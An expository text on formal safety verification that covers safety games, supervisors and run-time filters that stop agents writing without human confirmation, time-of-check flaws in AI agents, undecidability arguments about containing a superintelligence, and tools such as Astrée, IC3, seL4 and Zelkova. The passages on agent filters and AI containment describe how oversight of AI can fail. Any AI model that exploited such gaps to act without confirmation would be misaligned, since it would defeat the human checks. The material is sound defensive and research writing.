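A safety game treats the system and its environment as two players. The system wins if the run never enters an unacceptable state, whatever the environment does. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines a contract as realisable if the system has a strategy that ensures the guarantee G on every play where the environment satisfies the assumption A. Under this definition, a system that can make A false wins without ensuring G. Assumptions should therefore concern things the system cannot influence.

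If the environment in the file-permission example gains a new move, "expire", which can make C false at any time, the rule "no grant before confirmation" no longer keeps H false. H becomes true in this run: ask and get a yes, grant, expire, write. The old invariant, "W is true only if C is true", no longer holds, and the agent can reach six states, two of them with H true.

The rule "no write before confirmation" still holds because the filter still blocks any write while C is false. The agent can reach the same four states as before, and H is false in all of them.

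This result holds only if the check and the write are one step. Otherwise, the human can withdraw after the filter has found C true but before the write takes effect. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 realistic tasks to test agents for it. They tried rewriting prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools so that a check and the action that relies on it run together. Together, these measures cut the share of runs with the flaw from 12 to 8 per cent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

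### Writes that wait in a queue

Suppose the database puts each write in a queue and carries it out later. A new fact, Q, is true while a write is waiting. The agent's "write" makes Q true if W is true and otherwise does nothing. Confirmation can still expire, and the environment gets another move, "execute", which carries out the waiting write. This makes Q false, and it makes H true if C is false at that moment.

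A state is losing if from it the environment can force H to become true. The calculation starts from the states where H is already true and works backwards.

| States with H false | Environment's move | Losing? |
|---|---|---|
| Write queued, C false | "Execute" makes H true | Yes, found at step 1 |
| Write queued, C true | "Expire" leads to the row above | Yes, found at step 2 |
| No write queued (four states) | None leads to a losing state | No |

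Every state with a queued write is losing, even if the human had confirmed before the write entered the queue, so the only safe filter rejects all writes.

Freezing confirmation while a write is queued fixes the design. "Expire" is no longer available in the second row of the table, so step 2 finds nothing and that state becomes safe. The filter can then let a write join the queue whenever C is true. However, a human who has second thoughts after that is too late to stop the write. The freeze is also an assumption about the environment, so the designer has to enforce it, for instance by locking the confirmation record until the write finishes.

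Another repair is to make "execute" refusable by checking C again when the write takes effect. Gu and Zhu used a similar repair for an agent that releases software. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. When they modelled the completion of a rollout as refusable, the computed supervisor allowed deployments. But the deployment infrastructure finishes a rollout on its own once it has started. With completion correctly marked as uncontrollable, no safe supervisor allowed any deployment. The computed supervisor also stopped the human from approving releases, because an approval that nobody could use would have left the agent stuck. Adding a separate "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse made 30 of the model's 32 reachable states safe and let the agent deploy again.

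If neither repair is possible, the designer can still estimate the probability of an unconfirmed change. If each queued write has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught by a withdrawal, the chance of at least one unconfirmed change in 1,000 writes is about 9.5 per cent.

### The backward algorithm

The same calculation works for any safety game. Let U be the set of unacceptable states and Lₖ the states known to be losing after k steps:

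L₀ = U

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ {s : some uncontrollable move leads from s into Lₖ}

The algorithm stops when a step adds nothing. If the starting state is outside the final set L, a filter can keep the system safe, with the fewest possible restrictions, by refusing every controllable action that might lead into L. It refuses an action with several possible outcomes, such as "ask", if any of those outcomes is in L.

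The formula assumes that the system can always wait. When it can't, as with a car at speed, a state is also losing if every available action might lead to a losing state. Refusing everything is safe but useless, so Gu and Zhu also remove states from which the agent can no longer finish. They alternate this with removing losing states until neither step removes any more states.

With finitely many states, the algorithm terminates because every step except the last adds at least one state. The queue model has ten reachable states and needs three steps, counting the last one, which finds no new states. Larger models are harder, since 30 yes-or-no facts give about a billion combinations.

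The algorithm may run forever if there are infinitely many states. Suppose a budget starts at some whole number, the environment may subtract 1 at any time, and 0 is unacceptable. The algorithm's losing set starts as {0}, then grows to {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and so on. A person can see that every budget is losing, but the algorithm adds one number at a time and never finishes.

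## Replacing an unbounded state space with one that can be searched

A better algorithm than the backward search could handle the shrinking budget, but no algorithm can handle every program. Engineers therefore either build systems within a restricted class for which an algorithm exists, or replace the system with an abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only chosen facts about each state.

### Why no algorithm works for every program

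A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every input. Alan Turing's example from 1936 is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

Suppose a function halts(P, x) always correctly reported whether program P stops on input x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P, calls halts(P, P), and loops for ever if the result is "yes" or stops if it is "no". When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if halts(D, D) returns "yes" and stops if it returns "no". Either result is wrong, so the function cannot exist.

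Reachability is undecidable for the same reason. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program reaches a line marked "unsafe". Take any program T without such a line, and any input I, and write this program:

```
run T on input I
unsafe
```

The new program reaches the unsafe line exactly when T stops on I, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This kind of argument is called a reduction because it turns every case of a problem known to be unsolvable into a case of a new one.

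Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the difficulty extends to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and let q be a computable function that has it. For any program M and input w, we can build a program that takes an input y, runs M on w, and then returns q(y). This program computes q if M stops on w and otherwise returns nothing, so anyone who could decide whether it has the property could decide whether M stops on w. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

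If a program reaches the unsafe line, running it for long enough will show this. But no method can confirm that the line is unreachable in every case where it is.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite and a search of all its states would eventually end. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, which is too many to search in practice.

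### Does this rule out containing an AI?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper models the AI as a program R that reads the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. A containment procedure must stop R from acting if R(D) would harm humans and let it act otherwise. The proof replaces the unsafe line with a harmful action, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem.

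The theorem covers all programs, but a laboratory would need to check only the one it had built. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a single system by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. They reject a more restricted program because they think problems such as epidemics and climate change require a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input. In a preprint of the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) conceded that people run billions of unverified programs and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will cause a catastrophe, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

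Within weeks of the journal version, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the reduction but disputes its relevance. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but some statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, can be proved. Similarly, engineers can verify the particular programs they choose to write. A designer could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, though CSER adds that its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

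Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also argue for choosing the design. Although no single procedure can determine whether any given AI model is aligned, designers can construct an endless list of aligned models from operations already proved aligned. Melo and colleagues would also require every run to end after finitely many steps. The construction works only if the operations remain safe when combined. In the file-permission example, neither "grant" nor "write" makes H true on its own from the starting state, but "grant" followed by "write" does.

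The definition of containment is also very demanding because it requires the procedure to allow every harmless program. A more cautious procedure could run a program only when it had a proof of safety. It would refuse some harmless programs, but no theorem rules it out. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best practical outcome is a small but positive error rate. That is true of a checker judged on whether it labels every program correctly, but all its errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

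Coding agents run arbitrary programs they have just written, so they do not satisfy CSER's proposed restriction. The run-time filter in the file-permission example still keeps H false whatever code the agent runs, provided that the code can access production only through the filter.

### Systems for which an algorithm exists

Several classes of system allow some unlimited behaviour and still have an algorithm that always decides reachability. In each case, a small extension to the class can make reachability undecidable.

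| Class | What it can contain | Reachability | Extension that makes it undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite system | A fixed number of states | Decidable, in time proportional to the number of states and transitions | Unlimited general-purpose memory |
| Pushdown system | Finite control plus one stack of any height, as in procedures that call themselves | Decidable in polynomial time | A second stack |
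| Petri net | Counters that a step can raise or lower but not test for zero | Decidable, but Ackermann-complete | Zero tests on two counters |
| Timed automaton | Clocks that run at the same speed, which a step can reset or compare with fixed numbers | Decidable, with memory polynomial in the size of the description | One clock that can pause and resume |
| Hybrid automaton | Quantities such as temperature that change continuously, at different rates | Undecidable in general, decidable for some restricted classes | In one decidable class, letting a quantity keep its value when its permitted rates change |

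Even a change as small as adding a second stack makes the halting problem apply again. A program with one stack can read only the top item and must discard it to see the next. A second stack lets the program move items across instead of discarding them, so the two stacks work like the left and right halves of a tape, and a machine with a tape can run any program.

An algorithm for deciding reachability can exist and still be unusable. Petri nets, which are equivalent to vector addition systems, can model anything that engineers can count. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) gives threads in a program and molecules in a chemical reaction as examples. According to *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026), researchers have known for over 40 years that reachability in these systems is decidable, but settled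 its complexity only recently. The 2019 paper proved an upper bound, and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) showed that the worst case reaches that bound.

"Ackermann-complete" means that the worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function. One version of this function gives 3, 7 and 61 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and for 4 it gives a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fixing the number of counters gives a smaller bound, but for most fixed numbers the proven lower and upper bounds are still far apart. Many nets used in practice are much easier than the worst case.

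Timed automata take less computation to analyze but are still hard. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) cites a result that two clocks are enough for the full difficulty shown in the table.

### Intervals, widening and narrowing

Most programs fall outside the decidable classes, so a tool that always finishes has to over-approximate the reachable states. Abstract interpretation does this by running the program on sets of values instead of single values. Its simplest form keeps one interval for each variable, from the lowest possible value to the highest.

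Consider a server that reads requests for ever and counts them in batches:

```
n = 0
loop forever
    read a request
    if n < 100 then n = n + 1
    else n = 0
```

The tool must find an interval that contains every value of n at the top of the loop. It starts with [0, 0], the value before the first pass. A pass through the loop can produce 1, so the smallest interval that covers both values is [0, 1]. The next pass gives [0, 2], then [0, 3], and so on. The interval would stop growing by itself at [0, 100], but with a limit of a billion this would take a billion passes, and with no limit it would never stop.

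Widening cuts this iteration short. When the upper end rises from 0 to 1, the tool moves it straight to infinity, which gives [0, ∞). Another pass produces nothing outside this interval, so the interval contains every reachable value, but it is too large to be useful.

Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision by running one more pass from the widened interval. The test splits [0, ∞) into two parts. Values from 0 to 99 become values from 1 to 100, and values of 100 or more become 0. Together with the starting value of 0, the results fit in [0, 100]. A further pass leaves this interval unchanged, which proves that n never exceeds 100, however many requests arrive. The interval is an inductive invariant, so a separate program can check it with a single pass.

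Now change the last line so that the server stops counting at 100 instead of resetting:

```
    else n = n
```

The true reachable values are the same, but narrowing no longer works. Starting from [0, ∞), values from 0 to 99 still become values from 1 to 100, but values of 100 or more stay as they are, so the result is [0, ∞) again and further passes cannot shrink it. This version lacks the reset, which happened to remove the impossible large values that widening had introduced in the first version.

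A widening threshold repairs this. The engineer gives the tool a list of numbers to try before infinity, and when a bound grows, the tool moves it to the next number on the list. For an interval whose upper end rises from b to b′, the rule is

new upper end = the smallest threshold h with h ≥ b′

If 100 is on the list, the analysis moves the upper end to 100 when it sees the rise from 0 to 1. Another pass maps [0, 100] into itself, so the analysis stops with the exact answer. If the list contains only powers of two, the tool tries 2, 4, 8 and so on until it stops at 128. The interval [0, 128] is correct, but it would cause a false alarm if the specification forbade values above 120.

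A tool can often take its thresholds from the constants in the program, but some bounds do not appear there. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) considers loops that repeatedly replace X with αX + β, where 0 ≤ α < 1. If X starts at x₀, |X| never exceeds any number at least as large as both |x₀| and |β|/(1 − α). For X = 0.9X + 5 starting at 0, the smallest such bound is 50. Powers of two also work as thresholds here, because 0.9 × 64 + 5 = 62.6, which is below 64.

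### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control code

Blanchet and colleagues built their analyser, Astrée, for control programs structured like the request loop. Each program repeats forever, reading its sensors, computing, writing its outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. They wanted to prove that the code never divides by zero, overflows or reads outside an array. To represent the environment, they assumed ranges for some sensor values and a maximum running time for the system.

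Their main program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global and static variables. The analyser they started with raised 1,200 false alarms. The program had run for ten years without any of the errors it reported, so they treated the alarms as faults in the analysis and traced their causes one at a time.

Many of the false alarms arose because separate intervals discard the relations between variables. If X lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts X − 0.2X in [−0.2, 1], since it treats the two copies of X as unrelated. Rewriting the expression as 0.8X gives the correct [0, 0.8]. In another example, a program sets B to record whether X is zero and later divides by X only if B is false. Intervals for B and X cannot express this connection, so the researchers added small decision trees that keep different ranges of X for each value of B. They limited each tree to three yes-or-no variables,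 because allowing up to 36 had made the analysis far too slow.

These refinements reduced the 1,200 false alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, where the tool began, reports that by November 2003 Astrée could prove the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software free of run-time errors without human help. That program also had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports a later analysis of the A380's flight-control code that took 14 hours and raised no false alarms.

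Even a low rate of false alarms is too high for such code. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a rate of 5 per cent on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof. Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, say in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that users must reduce even a small initial number of false alarms to zero.

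Astrée achieved this on programs that use no recursion, allocate no memory while running and restrict their use of pointers. Its successor, AstréeA, was applied to 1.6 million lines of avionics software in which several tasks run at once. According to *Ingénierie Numérique et Sécurité*, published by the French national research agency (ANR), the first phase took four years and produced an analyser that could process the full program but raised many alarms. Proving that a program has no run-time errors also does not show that its control commands are right for the aircraft.

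### Predicate abstraction and refinement

Astrée's developers found the missing facts by hand. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates that search. It is usually combined with predicate abstraction, which replaces each program state with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about it. Ten questions give at most 1,024 abstract states, even if the program has infinitely many concrete states.

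The rule "never more refunds than purchases" needs counters with no upper limit. Let p be the number of purchases and r the number of refunds, both starting at 0. A third variable, ok, starts false, and the shop's software has three actions:

- buy: adds 1 to p.
- check: sets ok to true if r < p, and to false otherwise.
- pay: if ok is true, adds 1 to r and sets ok to false.

The unacceptable states are those with r > p. The tool begins with that single question and repeats these steps:

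1. Build the abstract model. It allows a step between two abstract states if any real state in the first has a step to any real state in the second.
2. Search the abstract model for a run to an unacceptable state. If there is none, the system is safe, because the abstract model allows everything that the real system can do.
3. If there is one, ask a solver whether the real program can follow the same actions. If it can, the tool has found a real error.
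4. Otherwise, find a fact that explains why the run is impossible, add it as a new question, and return to step 1.

| Questions | Bad run in the abstract model | Why the real system cannot follow it | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| r > p | pay | ok is false at the start | ok |
| r > p, ok | check, pay | "Check" makes ok true only if r < p | r < p |
| r > p, ok, r < p | None | | |

The final model has three reachable abstract states: r equals p and ok is false, r is less than p and ok is true, and r is less than p and ok is false. All three are acceptable, so refunds can never exceed purchases, whatever the order of the actions.

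The procedure may not finish, because step 4 can choose an unhelpful fact. After the second failed run, the questions "is r equal to 0?" and "is p equal to 0?" would also rule that run out. The abstract model would then allow "buy, check, pay, check, pay". The tool could exclude this run by adding questions about the value 1, but a longer run would then need the value 2, and so on for ever. The comparison r < p rules out all these runs at once. CEGAR therefore depends heavily on how the solver generalises from a single run.

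### Any number of components

Backward search can also finish on an infinite system if larger states are never safer. Suppose any number of agents share one write permit. A waiting agent can take a free permit and start writing, a writing agent can return its permit and wait again, and new agents can join at any time. A state is unsafe if two agents are writing at once. A forward search never ends, because the number of waiting agents can keep growing.

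The backward search starts from "at least two agents writing" and looks for the smallest states from which that can happen.

| Pattern | How it leads to two agents writing |
|---|---|
| Two agents writing | Already there |
| One agent writing and one free permit | Another agent joins and takes the permit |
| Two free permits | Two agents join and take them |

Every further step back leads to a state that contains one of these patterns, so the search stops. The initial state, with one free permit and nobody writing, contains none of them, so the system is safe for any number of agents.

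Systems on which this method works are called well-structured. They need an ordering of states, here "at least as many of everything", that meets four conditions:

- A larger state can match every step of a smaller one and end in a state at least as large as the smaller one's result.
- Anything larger than an unacceptable state is also unacceptable.
- No infinite list of states exists in which no state is at least as large as an earlier one. This makes the search terminate, and it always holds for a fixed number of counts.
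- The tool can compute the smallest states that lead to a given pattern in one step.

The shrinking budget violates the second condition because a budget of 0 is unacceptable but a budget of 1 is acceptable. A rule such as "start writing only if nobody else is writing" violates the first, since adding a writer removes a possible step. An engineer can restore the first condition by dropping the test for other writers, but this may cause false alarms.

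Coverability is the question of whether a Petri net can reach at least given token counts. Deciding this is far easier than deciding whether the net can reach exact counts, because it takes at most exponential memory. Charles Rackoff proved the classic bound, and *Coverability in VASS Revisited* improves it.

A cutoff is another way to cover systems of every size. It is a number c such that if all systems with up to c components are safe, every larger system is safe too. For the permit example, c is 2. If two agents end up writing together in some run, they can still make the same moves after every other agent's steps are deleted. The other agents could only hold a permit or return one they had taken, so deleting their steps never leaves fewer permits free. Any failure in a large system would therefore also appear with two agents, and checking that case takes three states.

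This argument requires that the agents follow the same rules, that the failure involves only two of them, and that no agent makes a new step possible for another except by giving back something it took. If the system issued a second permit whenever ten agents were waiting, tests with two to nine agents would find nothing, but a tenth agent would make the failure possible. No algorithm can find a cutoff for every design, because n simple components can act as n cells of a computer's memory. Deciding whether some number of them can reach a bad state is then as hard as the halting problem.

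### What automatic tools manage today

The annual Competition on Software Verification compares tools that use these methods on programs that the tools' developers did not write specially for them. The 2026 edition, which Beyer and Strejček (2026) describe in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, had 36,402 tasks on C programs. In each task, a tool checks whether a program has a given property, such as never reaching a certain function or never overflowing. The tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

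| Overall rank | Tool | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved the most tasks but came second, because the scoring balances the categories and gives two points for a correct proof but only one for a correctly reported error. A tool loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so it does better to give no answer than to guess. For many tasks, a separate program must also confirm the evidence behind the answer. UAutomizer gave another 736 correct answers that no such program confirmed.

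The same tool might solve some of the remaining tasks with more time, and others contain features it does not support, so the number of unsolved tasks does not directly measure undecidability. Real software is still difficult, though. In the software systems category, which includes Linux device drivers, the winner, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks. Like Astrée, Mopsa uses abstract interpretation, but it has to analyze code from many sources instead of one family of control programs.

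Wrong proofs, the more dangerous kind of mistake, are rare. Across all the C tasks, Goblint, another tool based on abstract interpretation, proved 10,364 programs correct without a wrong proof. UAutomizer proved 11,686 and got three wrong. In the category for concurrent programs, a new entrant called iekke placed third, solving 2,473 tasks but producing 22 wrong proofs. Wrong proofs can occur even when a tool's method guarantees an over-approximation, because the tool is a large program that can contain mistakes.

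## Proving that a program cannot reach an unacceptable state

Wrong proofs are easier to catch when a tool supplies an inductive invariant along with its answer. Finding the invariant may take a large program hours, but a much smaller program can check that it holds in every initial state, is preserved by every transition, and excludes every unacceptable state.

### The three proof obligations

Let I be the proposed invariant. The proof has three obligations:

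- Start: every starting state satisfies I.
- Step: if a state satisfies I, so does every state that one permitted move can lead to.
- Safety: no state that satisfies I is unacceptable.

The start and step obligations together imply that every reachable state satisfies I, and the safety obligation then implies that no reachable state is unacceptable. To check the step obligation, a solver looks for a state that satisfies I and has a successor that does not. The solver does not check whether the system can reach that state, which keeps the computation small but makes the check fail for some conditions that are true in every reachable state.

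The file-permission agent with the rule "no grant before confirmation" has this problem. The obvious choice for I is "H is false", which is true in all three reachable states. The start and safety obligations hold, but the step obligation fails because "write" makes H true when W is true and C is false. The agent can never reach that state, since "grant" works only when C is true, but "H is false" does not rule it out.

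Adding the missing fact repairs the proof. Let I be ¬H ∧ (W → C). The start obligation holds because H, W and C all start false. Safety holds because I includes ¬H. The step obligation requires checking every action.

| Action | Why W → C stays true | Why H stays false |
|---|---|---|
| ask | It can make C true but never false, and it does not change W | It does not change H |
| grant | It makes W true only when C is already true | It does not change H |
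| write | It changes neither W nor C | It makes H true only if W is true and C is false, which W → C rules out |
| halt | It changes nothing | It changes nothing |

Engineers call this strengthening the invariant. The added fact, W → C, describes nothing harmful, and nobody would have put it in the specification. Much of the work in a large proof is finding facts like it.

### Searching to a fixed depth

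Bounded model checking skips the invariant and looks for a failing run directly. Write Init(s) for "s is a starting state", T(s, s′) for "one step leads from s to s′" and U(s) for "s is unacceptable". The tool asks a solver for states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (U(s₀) ∨ … ∨ U(sₖ))

Any solution is a run that the modelled system can follow. The original agent, without the rule, has no solution at k = 1 but has the solution "grant, write" at k = 2. An engineer who stopped at depth 1 would find no violation, even though the agent is unsafe.

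Finding no unacceptable state within k steps is a full proof only if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. For the restricted agent, two steps are enough. For a system with 30 yes-or-no facts, the number of steps needed could be as high as a billion, and finding that number can be as hard as the original problem.

### k-induction

k-induction extends the step obligation from one state to several in a row. The tool uses bounded model checking to show that the first k states of every run are acceptable. It then shows that any k consecutive acceptable states, reachable or not, can lead only to another acceptable state. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

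Raising k alone does not prove "H is false" for the restricted agent, because the agent could start in the troublesome state, with W true and C false, ask any number of times without getting an answer, and then write. The usual remedy is to require the k states to be all different, which is legitimate because the shortest run to a failure never repeats a state. The proof then succeeds at k = 2, without anyone having to think of W → C. Only a write from the troublesome state can make H true, and no other acceptable state leads there, so the solver cannot find two different states to put before the failure.

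On a finite system, this version eventually proves every safe property, though k may have to be impractically large.

### IC3

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds the strengthening facts itself. It is also known as property-directed reachability. For each number i, it keeps a list of conditions that are true in every state the system can reach in at most i steps. On the restricted agent, it can proceed as follows:

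1. It looks for an acceptable state from which one action causes a failure, and finds the state where only W is true.
2. It asks whether the starting state leads there in one step. It does not, because "grant" has no effect while C is false.
3. It looks for a simple condition that excludes the state. "W is false" is true of everything within one step of the start, so IC3 adds it to the list for i = 1.
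4. "W is false" fails at i = 2, because "ask" followed by "grant" can make W true. IC3 uses the weaker condition W → C instead.
5. W → C also holds at i = 3, so the lists for 2 and 3 are the same. Every step therefore preserves the conditions on the list, and IC3 returns ¬H ∧ (W → C).

If IC3 finds in step 2 that some state leads to the troublesome one, it repeats the check on that earlier state. A chain of such states that reaches back to the start is a real failing run. IC3 always finishes on a finite system, given enough time and memory, but versions for infinite systems may run forever.

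### Interactive proof, and when to choose each method

In interactive proof, a person writes the argument in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq, and the software checks every step. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the method needs human creativity but is not limited to particular properties or to state spaces small enough to search.

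| Method | What it produces | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | A failing run, or a clean result to depth k | The design is new and probably has bugs |
| k-induction | A proof, if a few steps of history are enough | The property is nearly inductive, as in many controllers |
| IC3 | A failing run or an invariant | The system is finite and nobody knows the invariant, as in many hardware designs |
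| Interactive proof | A proof of anything the person can argue | The program has complex data structures, many systems will depend on it, and it changes slowly |

A sensible project starts with bounded model checking, because a proof attempt on a faulty design wastes time.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, reduced to as little code as possible. A single bug there can do arbitrary damage to everything that runs on top. Its developers finished the first proof in 2009.

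The kernel has three descriptions: an abstract specification of what each system call does, an executable specification of the algorithms and data structures, and the C code that implements them. The central proof establishes refinement, meaning that the C code can do only what the executable specification allows, and the executable specification does only what the abstract specification allows. An engineer can therefore prove an invariant about the short abstract specification, and it also applies to the C code.

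The figures below come from Klein and colleagues and from Heiser (2026), in *seL4*.

| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code in the first proof | 8,500 lines |
| Proof script for that code | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |
| Integrity proof | 7.4 person-months |
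| Confidentiality proof, with the changes it required | 40.7 person-months |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | About 2 person-years |

The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 of the 11 person-years, and 80 per cent of that effort went into establishing invariants. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take 6 person-years to verify with the tools they had built. Small optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, and Heiser says only a highly reusable program justifies the effort.

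Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof then found another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The main result, functional correctness, is that the C code behaves exactly as its specification says. Further proofs show that the kernel stops programs from changing data without permission (integrity), interfering with each other's access to resources (availability) and obtaining each other's confidential information (confidentiality). Proving confidentiality took more than five times as much effort as proving integrity because confidentiality compares runs, so refinement does not automatically preserve it in the code. The team first had to remove nondeterministic choices from the abstract specification, which took 18.5 person-months.

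The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the results depend on:

- The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation memory correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a valid initial state. The start obligation depends on this.
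- The developers identified every condition needed for virtual memory not to disturb the kernel's own memory accesses. The proof assistant does not force this list to be complete.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

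The defects found so far match this list. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. This is the developers' own account, but the claim is specific and the code is open source.

The proofs do not cover every version of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness for 64-bit Intel-type processors. Heiser reported in March 2026 that verification covered only a single processor core and that two other proofs were unfinished. The Foundation's *seL4 News* has since announced both proofs, one of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm and one of functional correctness on RISC-V for a version that controls how much processor time each task gets. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0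 Release* (2026) notes that work on this version exposed a number of the bugs fixed in that July release. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs' scope. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems.

seL4 runs in military drones and, since 2024, in electric cars made by NIO. A verified kernel keeps the programs on top of it apart, but each program can still make its own mistakes with the access it has.

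### Amazon's access policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage in units called buckets, and customers write policies that determine who may do what with each one. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that checks these policies automatically. AWS decides each request separately, from the policy and the request's details, so the check doesn't require finding an invariant that holds over a long run. It is difficult because user names, file names and network addresses combine into far too many possible requests to list.

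Zelkova turns the policy into a formula whose variables describe one unknown request. A policy contains "allow" and "deny" statements, and a request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does:

Allowed = (allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

The question "can anyone outside reach this bucket?" then becomes a search for a request that satisfies

Allowed ∧ ¬Trusted

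where Trusted describes the requests that the owner means to accept. Zelkova passes the formula to SMT solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true and can reason about text and numbers as well as yes-or-no facts. If no values work, no possible request gets in from outside.

Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course. Its policy lets everyone read every file in the course's bucket, except that students may not read the exam answers. Suppose the university trusts only requests from its own network. The query is

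read ∧ course file ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers) ∧ ¬university network

One solution is a stranger on another network who reads the answers, because the "deny" statement mentions only students. If the "allow" statement also required the university network, a request satisfying the formula would have to come from both inside and outside that network. The solver could reject the formula at once, without trying any names or files.

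A policy can also fail when a condition is vacuously true. In another of the paper's examples, a condition with the prefix "ForAllValues" appears to limit a message queue to one approved source. But it only requires that any source the request names be the approved one, so a request that names no source passes, and anyone can send messages. Zelkova detects this because its formula has a separate variable for whether the source is present.

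In the worst case, these queries are extremely hard, because policies can contain wildcards that match any text. In practice, Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly selected queries within 160 milliseconds. It ran several solvers at once and took the first answer, and it returned "unknown" if they ran out of time. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Some repeat the check whenever a policy changes.

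Someone still has to define Trusted, and AWS's one-click protection against public access needed a definition that required no information from the customer. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy names, and treats the policy as public if it grants access to anyone else. This catches a careless wildcard but not a policy that names the wrong account. AWS has since applied automated reasoning to AI agents in a service called Greenlight, according to the news site ITWeb.

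### Invariants and proofs written by language models

Language models are well suited to proposing invariants because a verifier can easily reject wrong guesses. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a loop invariant and have a verifier check that it is correct and that it helps prove the required property. The second check is needed because "true" is an invariant of every program but proves nothing useful. They tested nine models on 866 problems derived from the Competition on Software Verification and found that extra training and sampling several candidates both improved the results.

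Small models can also generate invariants. In *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026) simplified and rewrote invariants produced by verifiers, then used them as training data. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters nearly doubled their share of correct invariants after being trained on this data. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 on total verification time.

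Writing a complete proof is harder, and success rates vary widely with the model and the task.

| Task | System | Proofs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 340 theorems from seL4 | Best result on an earlier benchmark, Selene | 27% |
| Existing theorems from FSCQ, a verified file system | Language models in a 2025 study | 38% |
| A different set of seL4 theorems | AutoReal-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model | 52% |
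| 460 proofs about systems software in Rust whose human versions used helper lemmas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% |
| The same 460 proofs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% |

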